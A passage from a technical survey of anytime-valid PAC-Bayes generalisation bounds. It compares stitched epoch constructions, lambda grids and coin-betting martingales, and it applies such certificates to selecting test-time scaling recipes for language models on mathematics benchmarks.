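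R(Q) ≤ R̂_n(Q) + λ/8 + [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)] / (λn).

This is Catoni's linear bound with "for all n" inside the probability, and it is no looser. In the running example, the best λ for n = 10,000 is still 0.403, which gives the same margin as before, 0.101. But λ stays fixed as n grows, so the term λ/8 does not shrink and the margin never falls below 0.050.

The argument still works for dependent data, as long as the expected loss of each hypothesis h on the next example, given the past, is always R(h).

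This argument does not work for the Bernoulli-KL form. Its exponential exp(n kl(R̂_n(h)‖R(h))) has mean ξ(n), which grows with n, and dividing by ξ(n) does not produce a supermartingale. For example, if a hypothesis with true risk ½ has made one mistake on two examples, the exponential is 1 and ξ(2) is 2.5, so the ratio is 0.4. Whether or not the hypothesis errs on the third example, the exponential becomes 1.185 and ξ(3) is 2.889, so the ratio rises to 0.410.

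### Reading the data backwards

For convex gaps such as kl, Chugg and colleagues reverse time. Suppose we know the losses of the first n examples but not the order in which they arrived. If the examples are independent draws, each is equally likely to have arrived last. The expected value of the previous average R̂_{n−1}(h) is therefore the mean of the n leave-one-out averages, which is R̂_n(h).

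If the gap is convex, then by Jensen's inequality the mean of the leave-one-out gaps is at least the gap at R̂_n(h). For example, if the losses are 0, 0 and 1 and the true risk is ½, the gap is kl(⅓‖½) ≈ 0.057. Leaving out one loss gives an average of ½ twice and 0 once, so the gaps are 0, 0 and 0.693, with mean 0.231. Going back one step therefore never lowers the expected gap. A sequence with this property is called a reverse submartingale.

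There is a version of Ville's inequality for non-negative reverse submartingales W_n:

Pr( W_n ≥ u for some n ≥ m ) ≤ E[W_m] / u.

The proof goes backwards from a large sample size N to m, stopping at the first n where W_n is at least u. Given the values seen so far, the expected value of W_m is at least W_n, and so at least u. Therefore E[W_m] is at least u times the probability that such an n exists. Since N can be arbitrarily large, the probability that W_n reaches u at any n ≥ m is at most E[W_m]/u, which depends only on the earliest sample size, m.

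Unlike the supermartingale argument, the reversal requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, and the loss function to stay fixed over time. Exchangeable examples need not be independent, as with draws without replacement from a finite population, but the bound on the exponential moment of kl also assumes independence.

### The stitched bound

Chugg and colleagues use epochs with base 2 and give epoch k the failure probability δ_k = δ/(ζ(2)(k + 1)²), where ζ(2) = π²/6 ≈ 1.645. The proof for the Bernoulli-KL form follows.

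1. Fix an epoch k and let m = 2^k be its first sample size. For each hypothesis and each n ≥ m, let W_n(h) = exp(m kl(R̂_n(h)‖R(h))). The exponent contains m, which stays fixed while n grows. The exponential is convex and increasing, so W_n(h) is a reverse submartingale, just as the gap is.
2. Let X_n be the average of W_n(h) over the prior. It is also a reverse submartingale, because the prior does not depend on the data.
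3. At n = m, the mean of X_m is at most ξ(m), and hence at most 2√m. By the reverse form of Ville's inequality, the probability that X_n reaches 2√m/δ_k at any n ≥ m is at most δ_k.
4. Outside that event, the change-of-measure inequality and Jensen's inequality give m kl(R̂_n(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ_k) for every n ≥ m and every Q.
5. The δ_k add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ none of the events occurs in any epoch. For each n, the user applies the inequality for the epoch that contains it.

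The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all n ≥ 1 and all Q,

kl(R̂_n(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ) + ln(ζ(2)(k + 1)²) ] / m, with k = ⌊log₂ n⌋ and m = 2^k.

Pinsker's inequality gives the square-root form on the same event, in which R(Q) is at most R̂_n(Q) plus the square root of half the right-hand side.

The term ln(ζ(2)(k + 1)²) is less than 2 ln ln(2n) + 1.3. At n = 10,000 it is 5.8, compared with 14.4 for the two-stage union bound. At n = 1 billion it is below 7.5, compared with 26.9. For sample sizes up to 16,383, this proof uses 14 bad events, while the two-stage union bound uses 16,383.

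A user who cares only about sample sizes from some planned m onwards needs only one event, which can use all of δ. The bound at m is then exactly the one given by the fixed-n theorem. It remains valid for every later n, but its complexity term stays at its value for m.

### The lag

In the running example, the current epoch began at 8,192, so the complexity term is 214.0/8,192 = 0.0261, compared with 0.0223 for the two-stage union bound.

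| Certificate at n = 10,000 | n fixed in advance | Union inside epochs | Stitched, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli-KL, empirical risk 0 | 0.0206 | 0.0220 | 0.0258 |
| Bernoulli-KL, empirical risk 0.02 | 0.0627 | 0.0647 | 0.0698 |
| Bernoulli-KL, empirical risk 0.05 | 0.1071 | 0.1095 | 0.1157 |
| Square-root margin | 0.1021 | 0.1055 | 0.1143 |

The stitched bound has the smaller numerator but gives the worse certificate in every row. It is tighter than the two-stage union bound only from n = 8,192 to about 8,520. At the end of the epoch, n = 16,383, its complexity term is still 0.0261, while the two-stage term has fallen to 0.0136. Chugg and colleagues acknowledge the lag and say they would have liked to use the current sample size but could not prove such a result.

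The exponent in step 1 cannot be larger than m, the first sample size of the epoch. Suppose it were s > m. A hypothesis with true risk r errs on all of the first m examples with probability r^m, and then kl(1‖r) = ln(1/r), so the exponential is r^(−s). The product r^(m−s) is unbounded as r approaches 0, so step 3 fails.

The same complexity term is available without a maximal inequality. The fixed-n theorem at m = 2^k holds for every Q at once, including a posterior trained later on more data. A user could therefore apply the theorem at each power of 2 with failure probability δ_k and measure the current posterior's errors on only the first 2^k examples. The maximal inequality lets the user measure errors on all n examples, which makes the empirical risk less noisy but does not reduce the complexity term.

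### The trade-off in the base

For a general base b, the epoch containing n starts at m, the smallest whole number that is at least b^k, where k = ⌊log_b n⌋. The divisor m is more than n/b, so a base close to 1 almost removes the lag. But a smaller base also creates more epochs, which increases the term ln(ζ(2)(k + 1)²) in the budget. Chugg and colleagues leave the choice of b to the user.

The table lists the complexity term multiplied by n so that the bounds can be compared. On this scale the fixed-n bound is 208 and the two-stage union bound is 223. The last column shows the value if 10,000 were the last sample size of its epoch.

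| Base b | Epoch starts at | Added by the epoch budget | n × complexity term | At the end of an epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 3.7 | 212 | about 2,100 |
| 2 | 8,192 | 5.8 | 261 | 427 |
| 1.1 | 9,413 | 9.6 | 232 | 240 |
| 1.01 | 9,938 | 14.2 | 224 | 225 |
| 1.001 | 9,991 | 18.8 | 227 | 227 |

Base 10 does well only because one of its epochs happens to start at 10,000. A user who knows roughly what sample size will matter for the certificate can choose the epochs so that one starts near it.

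Without such knowledge, the best base follows from a short calculation. Let A = KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ). At the end of an epoch, n times the complexity term is about

b · [ A + 0.5 + 2 ln(1 + ln n / ln b) ].

For b near 1, the factor b adds about A ln b, and each halving of ln b adds about 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.4 because it doubles the number of epochs. Their sum is smallest when ln b is about 2/A. More exactly, A should include the epoch budget. This gives b ≈ 1.009 in the running example and b ≈ 1.12 when the posterior equals the prior.

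The same formula shows when the stitched bound is worth using, a comparison that Chugg and colleagues do not make. With ln b = 2/A, the lag and the epoch budget together add about

2 ln A + 2 ln ln n + 1.1

to A. The two-stage union bound adds about ln n + 2 ln ln n. The double logarithms cancel, and the stitched bound is better when 2 ln A is less than about ln n, that is, when A is below the order of √n. Solving numerically with the constants included, the break-even divergence is about 60 at n = 10,000 and about 585 at n = 1,000,000. Above it, no choice of base makes the stitched bound better at the end of an epoch. The user must also fix the base before knowing the divergence. With b = 2 at n = 10,000, the stitched bound is better only for divergences below 25.

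Posteriors trained from a learned prior are usually well below these limits. For KL(Q‖P) = 5 and an empirical risk of 0.05, the stitched certificate with b = 2 is 0.0662, compared with 0.0679 for the two-stage union bound and 0.0620 for the fixed-n bound.

### Tuning λ to the middle of the epoch

For the square-root form, we can use epochs almost without lag. The linear bound above holds at every n for a fixed λ, but no single λ suits all sample sizes. We can therefore choose a different λ_k for each epoch k, apply Ville's inequality once for each λ_k with failure probability δ_k, and take a union bound over k.

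Suppose for the moment that the user knows KL(Q‖P) in advance, and let A_k = KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ_k). The best λ at sample size n is √(8A_k/n). For epoch k, take the value that is best at the geometric middle of the epoch, b^(k+1/2):

λ_k = √( 8A_k / b^(k+1/2) ).

At any n in the epoch, the ratio x of λ_k to the best λ is then √(n/b^(k+1/2)), which lies between b^(−1/4) and b^(1/4). By the formula for a wrong λ at a fixed n, the margin is ½(x + 1/x) times the best one, and therefore at most

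½ (b^(1/4) + b^(−1/4)) · √( A_k / (2n) ).

The factor is 1.015 for b = 2 and 1.17 for b = 10, and the divisor is the current sample size n. The loss is much smaller than the lag because M_n(h) includes the factor n in its exponent, so every new example counts in full. Only λ is out of date, and the margin changes little when λ is near its best value. The base also matters less, because the loss is now proportional to the square of ln b. The best ln b is about 4/√A, which gives b ≈ 1.3 in the running example.

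This construction comes from Howard and colleagues, who bound the running sum of a single sequence of observations. For each epoch they draw a straight line that the sum is unlikely ever to cross, choose its slope in the way just described, and replace the broken line by a smooth curve above it. For one hypothesis with losses between 0 and 1, their bound with b = 2 gives, for all n,

R(h) ≤ R̂_n(h) + 0.85 √( [ ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(5.2/δ) ] / n ).

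At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the margin is 0.020, compared with 0.012 for Hoeffding's inequality at a fixed n and 0.029 for the two-stage union bound. This bound assigns epoch k a failure probability proportional to 1/(k + 1)^1.4. An exponent closer to 1 loosens the bound at small sample sizes and tightens it at large ones. As both this exponent and the base approach 1, the leading constant approaches the smallest value permitted under the law of the iterated logarithm, but the constant terms grow without limit.

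### One grid for the sample size and the divergence

As with a fixed sample size, the user does not know KL(Q‖P) when choosing λ. Chugg and colleagues give an epoch-wise bound whose λ_k depends only on δ and the epoch. Ignoring the divergence leaves KL(Q‖P) outside the square root, which loosens the bound. For losses between 0 and 1, tuning λ_k this way gives a margin of about 0.28 in the running example.

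The obvious remedy is a grid of values of λ within each epoch, one for each range of the divergence. But the best λ depends on the sample size and the divergence only through the ratio n/A, so many of the values for different epochs coincide. A single grid is enough:

λ_i = √8 · b^(−(2i+1)/4), for i = 0, 1, 2, …, with failure probability δ/((i + 1)(i + 2)).

The value λ_i suits every n and A with n/A between b^i and b^(i+1), where A now includes ln((i + 1)(i + 2)/δ). The epochs now divide the range of n/A instead of the range of n, and the loss factor is unchanged. After training, the user computes the margin for each i and reports the smallest.

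In the running example with b = 2, the best choice is i = 5. The grid adds ln 42 = 3.7 to the numerator, and the margin is 0.1017. This margin is valid at every sample size, yet it is slightly tighter than the 0.1021 from the square-root form for a fixed n, which has ln(2√n) = 5.3 in place of ln 42.

Balsubramani (2015), in *PAC-Bayes Iterated Logarithm Bounds for Martingale Mixtures*, had already noticed that a random stopping time and an unknown posterior pose the same difficulty, because both require many values of λ at once. Earlier PAC-Bayes work on martingales had handled the posterior with a union bound over a grid of λ values. Balsubramani instead averages over a random λ and obtains a bound that holds for all posteriors and all sample sizes beyond a starting point, with a penalty of order ln ln n, but with larger constants. In the running example, with the variance at its maximum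 of ¼, the bound starts at about 2,800 examples and has a margin of 0.149 at n = 10,000.

The penalty cannot be made much smaller than this. *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) uses Ville's inequality and a geometric grid to decide, while a language model is still generating text, whether there is enough evidence to certify the answer. The paper gives a penalty of ln(ln(t)/δ) after t steps. In a union bound, this would correspond to giving epoch k a share of δ proportional to 1/k, but such shares have an infinite sum, which is why Howard and colleagues need an exponent above 1.

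The grid also gives an anytime certificate that adapts to small empirical risks. Catoni's gap function C_β(r̂, r) is linear in the empirical risk r̂, so exp(nC_β(R̂_n(h), R(h))) is a product with one factor per example. Each factor has mean at most 1, so the product is a supermartingale, and Catoni's 2007 bound holds at every n for a fixed β. Chugg and colleagues derive this bound from their stitched theorem, with its lag, but reversing time is unnecessary because the gap is linear. Using the λ_i with b = 2 as the grid for β gives the following certificates at n = 10,000 and an empirical risk of 0.05.

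| Bound | Valid at | KL(Q‖P) = 5 | KL(Q‖P) = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli-KL | one n | 0.0620 | 0.1071 |
| Union inside epochs | every n | 0.0679 | 0.1095 |
| Stitched, b = 2 | every n | 0.0662 | 0.1157 |
| Catoni's bound with a grid for β | every n | 0.0616 | 0.1068 |

Using a grid loosens the bound because the best β is not known in advance. The fixed-n Bernoulli-KL form is loosened for the same reason by its ln(2√n) term, and validity at every n then adds no further looseness. The grid is weaker at an empirical risk of 0 because the best β there is infinite but the largest value in the grid is 2.38. For a divergence of 200, the grid gives a certificate of 0.0222 and the fixed-n form gives 0.0206. Adding larger values of β would narrow the difference.

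With supermartingales, the user can also replace the prior as data arrive. The reversed argument does not allow this, because a prior learned from the earliest examples depends on their order. Chugg and colleagues give a theorem for this, in which the i-th change of prior adds ln((i + 1)(i + 2)) to the numerator. But the bound as stated still counts the examples from which the user learned the new prior. This is the same error as tuning the prior to the coin tosses, since the average over the new prior may start above 1. The sum over examples has to restart at each change, so that the certificate uses only data that arrived after the user fixed the current prior.

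## Certificates for every sample size without epochs

The stitched proof needs epochs because exp(n kl(R̂_n(h)‖R(h))) divided by its mean ξ(n) is not a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality does not apply to it. Jang, Jun and colleagues (2023), in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting*, use a martingale that is never smaller than exp(n kl(R̂_n(h)‖R(h))) divided by roughly √(πn). Their certificate holds at every sample size outside a single bad event. It also implies that the ordinary Bernoulli-KL bound with 2√n, which Maurer proved for one sample size at a time, holds at all sample sizes simultaneously.

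### Betting on the next mistake

Take a hypothesis h whose true risk r lies strictly between 0 and 1, and imagine a casino that accepts bets on whether h will err on the next example. At fair odds, the casino multiplies money on a mistake by 1/r if h errs, and money on a correct answer by 1/(1 − r) if h is right. A bettor starts with 1 and always puts a share s of the current wealth on a mistake and the rest on a correct answer. After n examples with losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ, the wealth is

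V_n(h, s) = Π [ ℓ_i s/r + (1 − ℓ_i)(1 − s)/(1 − r) ], multiplied over i from 1 to n.

If a loss lies between 0 and 1, the casino pays both bets in proportion. The mean loss is r, so each factor has mean s + (1 − s) = 1, and the wealth is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its current value. The bets are used only in the proof, so nobody needs to place them or know r.

Suppose r is 0.1 but h makes only 2 mistakes on 100 examples. A bettor with s = 0.02 multiplies the wealth by 0.2 at each mistake and by 1.089 at each correct answer, and ends with 168 times the starting wealth. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever grows that much in a fair game is at most 1 in 168. For 0/1 losses with average p, the best fixed share is s = p, which multiplies the wealth by exp(n kl(p‖r)).

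The bettor cannot know p in advance, so they spread the initial money over all shares s between 0 and 1, with density 1/(π√(s(1 − s))). The total wealth V_n(h) is the average of V_n(h, s) under this density, and it is also a martingale. With 0/1 losses, this strategy is equivalent to betting with an estimated error rate of (k + ½)/(n + 1) after k mistakes on n examples. In the example above, the bettor's final wealth is 13 instead of 168.

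The logarithm of the ratio between the best fixed share's wealth and the bettor's own is the bettor's regret. To bound it, multiply out the product. For any losses it has the form

V_n(h, s) = Σ c_k s^k (1 − s)^(n−k), summed over k from 0 to n,

where the coefficients c_k are non-negative and do not depend on s. The mixture's wealth is the same sum with s^k (1 − s)^(n−k) replaced by its average, Γ(k + ½)Γ(n − k + ½)/(πΓ(n + 1)), where Γ is the gamma function. The ratio of two such sums is at most the largest ratio of matching terms. Thomas Cover and Erik Ordentlich showed in 1996 that the worst cases are k = 0 and k = n, which give

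g(n) = √π Γ(n + 1) / Γ(n + ½).

The regret is therefore at most ln g(n) for any losses. For n = 100, g(n) is 17.7, and the ratio in the example is 12.8.

Orabona and Jun (2021), in *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio*, applied this regret bound to estimating a single mean. They trace the ideas to Jean Ville's 1939 thesis and to information theory, which uses the same mixture to compress data and choose investments. Ville also proved that in coin betting, only mixtures of fixed shares give a wealth that does not depend on the order of the outcomes. A certificate built on such a mixture therefore does not change if the user shuffles the examples already seen.

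### One event for all posteriors and sample sizes

Jang and colleagues combine the bettor with the usual PAC-Bayes argument.

1. Average V_n(h) over the prior. The prior does not depend on the data, so the average is a martingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, it ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ.
2. Outside that event, the change-of-measure inequality with φ(h) = ln V_n(h) gives E_Q[ln V_n(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) for every n and every Q.
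3. The regret bound puts the best fixed share in place of the mixture.

With probability at least 1 − δ, for all n and all Q,

E_Q[ max over s of ln V_n(h, s) ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(g(n)/δ).

The certificate from this betting bound is the largest average risk under Q among all assignments of true risks to hypotheses that satisfy the inequality. Jang and colleagues prove that the constraint is convex, so standard software can compute the certificate when there are few hypotheses.

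The Bernoulli-KL form follows because the logarithm is concave. For a loss ℓ between 0 and 1,

ln( ℓ s/r + (1 − ℓ)(1 − s)/(1 − r) ) ≥ ℓ ln(s/r) + (1 − ℓ) ln((1 − s)/(1 − r)).

Adding this up over the sample and setting s to the empirical risk p gives n times p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)), which is n kl(p‖r). The log-wealth of the best fixed share is thus at least n kl(R̂_n(h)‖R(h)), with equality for 0/1 losses. Since kl is convex, Jensen's inequality moves the average over Q inside, and for all n and all Q

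kl(R̂_n(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(g(n)/δ)] / n.

Each of these last two steps can loosen the certificate. Jensen's inequality does so when hypotheses under Q have different empirical risks. Suppose that in the running example half of the posterior's weight lies on hypotheses with an empirical risk of 0 and half on hypotheses with an empirical risk of 0.1. The Bernoulli-KL certificate is then 0.107, whereas bounding the average of the separate divergences gives 0.104.

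The concavity step loosens the bound when losses lie strictly between 0 and 1. For the earlier fixed hypothesis, whose 10,000 losses average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.02, solving the betting inequality directly gives a margin of about 0.0009, compared with 0.0014 for the empirical Bernstein inequality and 0.0113 for the Chernoff bound. The betting bound holds at every sample size.

### Maurer's 2√n already covers every sample size

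The factor g(n) is never larger than 2√n. Since Γ(x + 1) = xΓ(x), we have g(1) = 2 and

g(n) = g(n − 1) · 2n/(2n − 1).

The square of the multiplier is 4n²/(4n² − 4n + 1), which is less than 4n²/(4n² − 4n) = n/(n − 1). So g(n)² grows by a smaller factor than n does at every step, and g(n)/√n falls steadily from 2 towards √π ≈ 1.77. Hence g(n) ≤ 2√n, with equality only at n = 1, and

Pr( for all n ≥ 1 and all Q: kl(R̂_n(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n ) ≥ 1 − δ.

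This is identical to the classical theorem except that "for all n" is inside the probability. If a user fixes one prior at the start and computes the ordinary Bernoulli-KL certificate after every batch, the certificate is therefore valid throughout. The square-root form with ln(2√n/δ) is also valid at every n, by Pinsker's inequality, and so are the λ-bound, the quadratic bound and the mixed-rate bound.

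Jang and colleagues say only that their bound matches Maurer's up to a constant inside the logarithm. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues cite them for an anytime version with √(π(n + 1)), which is below 2√n for n ≥ 4. For n = 1, 2 and 3, the exact g(n) is needed.

This result is consistent with the law of the iterated logarithm, because ln(2√n) grows faster than ln ln n, the rate needed to cover the fluctuations of the average.

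The anytime bound is only slightly looser than the fixed-n bound with the exact moment ξ(n). At n = 10,000, ln g(n) is 5.18 and ln ξ(n) is 4.84, a difference of 0.34, which approaches (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.35 as n grows. Betting also explains why the two are so close. A bettor who knew n in advance could finish with exactly exp(n kl(R̂_n(h)‖r))/ξ(n), since this quantity has mean 1. The regret would be ln ξ(n) for every sequence of 0/1 losses, and no strategy has a smaller worst-case regret. Orabona and Jun credit the calculation for a known number of rounds to Yuri Shtar'kov in 1987. The fixed-n theorem is therefore also a betting bound, and the extra 0.35 comes from not knowing n in advance.

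Even this loss arises only for hypotheses that are almost always right or almost always wrong. For 0/1 losses the regret has an exact formula, and it is close to ln √(πn/2) when the numbers of mistakes and correct answers are both large. With 200 mistakes on 10,000 examples, the regret is 4.83, slightly below ln ξ(n).

The result also covers the procedure that Enabe and Provasi seem to have used in their simulation, which applies the fixed-n bound at level δ_k to every sample size in an epoch. They could have used all of δ without epochs. At n = 100, with a divergence of 1.93 and a weighted loss of zero, this would give a certificate of 0.075, compared with 0.124 under their two-stage budget.

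As with the linear bound, the losses may be dependent if each hypothesis's expected next loss is always R(h). The prior has to stay the same for all n, whereas a union bound over sample sizes allows a different prior for each n.

### The constructions side by side

The table gives the certificates for the running example at an empirical risk of 0.02. Each comes from inverting kl at the numerator divided by the divisor, except the last, which uses Catoni's 2007 bound with the grid of β values from the previous section.

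| Construction | Numerator | Divisor | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical theorem at one n, with 2√n | 208.3 | 10,000 | 0.0627 |
| Direct union, δ/(n(n + 1)) | 226.7 | 10,000 | 0.0652 |
| Two-stage union, b = 2 | 222.7 | 10,000 | 0.0647 |
| Stitched, b = 2 | 214.0 | 8,192 | 0.0698 |
| Betting, with g(n) | 208.2 | 10,000 | 0.0627 |
| Catoni's bound with a grid for β, b = 2 | 205.5 | 10,000 | 0.0623 |

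Every row except the first comes from a proof that covers all sample sizes, and the betting row shows that the first row's number is also valid at every sample size. For the Bernoulli-KL form with a single prior and independent data, neither union bound is now worth using, because each adds a positive amount to the numerator unnecessarily. The stitched bound is also looser than the classical formula at every n, for every base. Its epoch budget adds at least 0.5 to the numerator, and the lag loosens the bound more than replacing √n with √m tightens it.

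The grid for β gives the smallest certificate here partly by luck, as its value 1.189 is almost exactly the best β.

The choice between the betting bound and the two-stage union matters more when the divergence is small. For example, when KL(Q‖P) = 5, as after training from a learned prior, the numerator is 13.2 for the betting bound and 27.7 for the two-stage union.

### Experiments with the betting bound

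Jang and colleagues tested their betting bound on synthetic problems with known answers. They fixed the prior and posterior in advance, drew samples whose sizes doubled from 2 to 32,768, and averaged the confidence limits over 20 repetitions. They compared the bound with four earlier ones, including Maurer's and Tolstikhin and Seldin's, and with a variant of their own bound that replaces each hypothesis's log-wealth with n kl but skips the final Jensen step.

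One problem had two hypotheses, one with zero loss on every example and the other with a loss given by a fair coin toss. The other had seven hypotheses whose losses were smooth functions of a normally distributed input. The betting bound gave the narrowest interval in both, even though the competing bounds had to hold only at a fixed n. With coin-toss losses, the kl version coincided with the full betting bound, as it must for 0/1 losses, and both were tighter than Maurer's bound. With smooth losses, the kl version was clearly worse than the full bound and close to Maurer's.

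These problems are very different from a trained network. Their divergences are 0.04 and 0.15, so the result of the comparison depends mostly on the logarithmic terms and the shape of the losses. With a divergence of 200, the logarithmic terms would be a small part of the numerator.

For a continuous posterior, the user has to estimate the average log-wealth by sampling hypotheses. This is harder than estimating an error rate because log-wealth has no fixed upper limit. Jang and colleagues sample four independent groups of hypotheses and apply Markov's inequality to each, which multiplies the right-hand side of the bound by 2.11. In the running example, this would raise it from 208 to 440.

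In their test with a normal prior and posterior, the betting method still beat Maurer's bound at 32 examples once the groups were large enough. But the printed procedure for Maurer's bound overcorrects for sampling error. With m sampled hypotheses, it allows a kl gap of √(ln(2/δ)/m), while the test-set bound requires only ln(2/δ)/m. For 1,024 samples that is 0.060 instead of 0.0036, which biases the comparison towards betting. For a neural network with a Gaussian posterior, the kl certificate with the two inversions described earlier is the practical choice because it needs only error rates and now holds at every n.

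### Certifying a language model's settings

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* applies an anytime certificate to test-time scaling, which means using more computation on each question, for instance by sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common final answer. Engineers commonly try many combinations of prompt, number of samples and stopping rule, which the paper calls recipes, on the same labelled questions, then report the error of the best. With a uniform prior over M recipes, the KL term for choosing a single recipe is ln M.

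The paper first tests an ordinary interval on recorded answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. For each of four sets of recipes, it draws 3,000 random samples of 150 questions, picks the recipe with the fewest errors in each sample, and computes a standard 95% upper limit (the Wilson bound). For recipes fixed in advance, this limit fell below the error rate on the remaining questions in 4.2% to 6.8% of samples. For the selected recipe, it did so in about 8% of samples with 4 or 5 candidates and about 22% with 25 or 27. The PAC-Bayes certificate held in all 12,000 trials. Its permitted failure rate is 5%, so it is probably too cautious, and its formula supports this.

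At 659 questions, the certificate's numerator contains ln M, ln(1/δ), 3.9 from ln(2√n), and 13.0 from the direct union bound over sample sizes. The betting argument makes the 13.0 unnecessary, so the last column below omits it and uses g(n) in place of 2√n. MATH-500 is a set of 500 harder mathematics problems, half of them used for calibration.

| Questions and model | Calibration error | Held-out error | Printed certificate | Without the union |
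|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, gpt-4.1-mini | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.109 | 0.078 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.062 | 0.073 | 0.144 | 0.109 |
| MATH-500, gpt-4.1-mini | 0.280 | 0.296 | 0.470 | 0.399 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | 0.268 | 0.491 | 0.420 |

The paper attributes nearly all of the looseness to these two terms and names coin-betting as a possible replacement. For a finite list of recipes, it finds that separate anytime intervals, each with failure probability δ/M, are tighter still: 0.067, 0.098, 0.375 and 0.382 in the same order. PAC-Bayes is useful when the user wants to mix recipes or has infinitely many. Randomising over three tied winners among 27 recipes lowered a certificate from 0.198 to 0.193.

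An unequal prior can also keep the bound for favoured recipes from loosening as others are added. With half of the prior weight on a default family of 67 recipes, the bound for the best default stayed at 0.199 as the total number of recipes grew from 337 to 2,787. Under a uniform prior, it rose from 0.203 to 0.212.

The paper also proves that nobody can avoid paying for selection. Suppose that the recipes have independent 0/1 losses and that each recipe's certificate depends only on its own losses. Call the smallest value of n kl(empirical risk‖certificate) that a recipe's certificate ever allows its radius. If all the certificates hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, for δ up to ½, then

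Σ exp(−radius of recipe a) ≤ 4√(2n) δ, summed over all recipes a.

In the proof, an adversary sets each recipe's true risk just above its certificate at the empirical risk where the radius is smallest. That empirical risk occurs with probability at least exp(−radius)/√(2n), and when it does, the certificate fails at least half of the time. The recipes fail independently, so their failure probabilities add up to at most 2δ.

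With equal radii, each radius is at least ln(M/δ) − ln(4√(2n)). For 2,787 recipes and 250 questions, this lower limit is 6.4, while the betting bound achieves 14.3 and the paper's certificate 25.4. For 4 recipes and 659 questions, the limit is negative and therefore uninformative. Because the theorem concerns one fixed n, it gives a lower limit on the increase in radius needed to allow choosing among recipes, but not on the increase needed to allow stopping at any time.

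### What epochs are still for

The betting proof requires a game that is fair at every step and losses with known bounds. Peeling with a reverse submartingale requires only exchangeable examples, a convex gap and a bound on the gap's mean at the start of each epoch.

When losses have no upper limit but a variance of at most 1, Chebyshev's inequality gives a margin of 1/√(nδ) for a fixed hypothesis, or 0.045 in the running example. The direct union with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) multiplies this by more than 12,000. Using one event per epoch, with b = 2 and the budget of Chugg and colleagues, gives a margin of 0.89, which is 20 times the fixed-n margin but shrinks as n grows.

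Another case is sampling without replacement from a finite population, where drawing many mistakes makes the next one less likely, so bets at fixed odds are no longer fair. The draws are still exchangeable, and Hoeffding showed that the mean of a convex function of their sum is no larger than it would be with replacement. Maurer's moment bound and the stitched theorem therefore still hold.

Peeling with the grid of λ values from the previous section can also replace the (ln n)/2 in the betting bound's ln g(n) with a term of order ln ln n. For a single untrained hypothesis and δ = 0.05, the numerators of the square-root margin are as follows.

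| Sample size | Betting | Grid for λ, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.2 | at most 8.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.5 | at most 9.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 13.9 | at most 9.9 |

If the divergence is 200, the same savings are a percent or two of the numerator and hardly change the certificate. Howard and colleagues note that geometric epochs are also standard in proofs of the law of the iterated logarithm. They attribute much of the looseness in older versions to the boundary used within each epoch. Some authors used a constant boundary where a sloping line is tighter, and Darling and Robbins chose lines that fit best at the start of the epoch, so they were loose at its end.

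Bettors can reach the same rate without epochs. Orabona and Jun replace the mixture over shares with one that Herbert Robbins proposed in 1970. It puts more money on shares close to the fair one, because the best share ends up there in long games. A bettor can also split the initial money equally between the two mixtures. The total wealth is then at least half of what the better mixture would have reached with all the money, so the regret bound is within ln 2 of the better of the two bounds at every sample size.

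The law of the iterated logarithm implies that no method can do better than order ln ln n at all large sample sizes. Duchi (2024), in *An information-theoretic lower bound in time-uniform estimation*, instead uses a reduction to a sequence of increasingly hard statistical tests to prove lower bounds for intervals that hold at every n. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) attains the exact constant of the law for unbounded observations that satisfy a moment condition, by applying Ville's inequality to a grid of bets that becomes finer as data arrive.

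*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that all anytime bounds share one total failure probability, so a bound that is tighter at very large n must be looser at smaller ones. For that reason, the paper says mixtures like the one behind g(n) may be preferable in practice.
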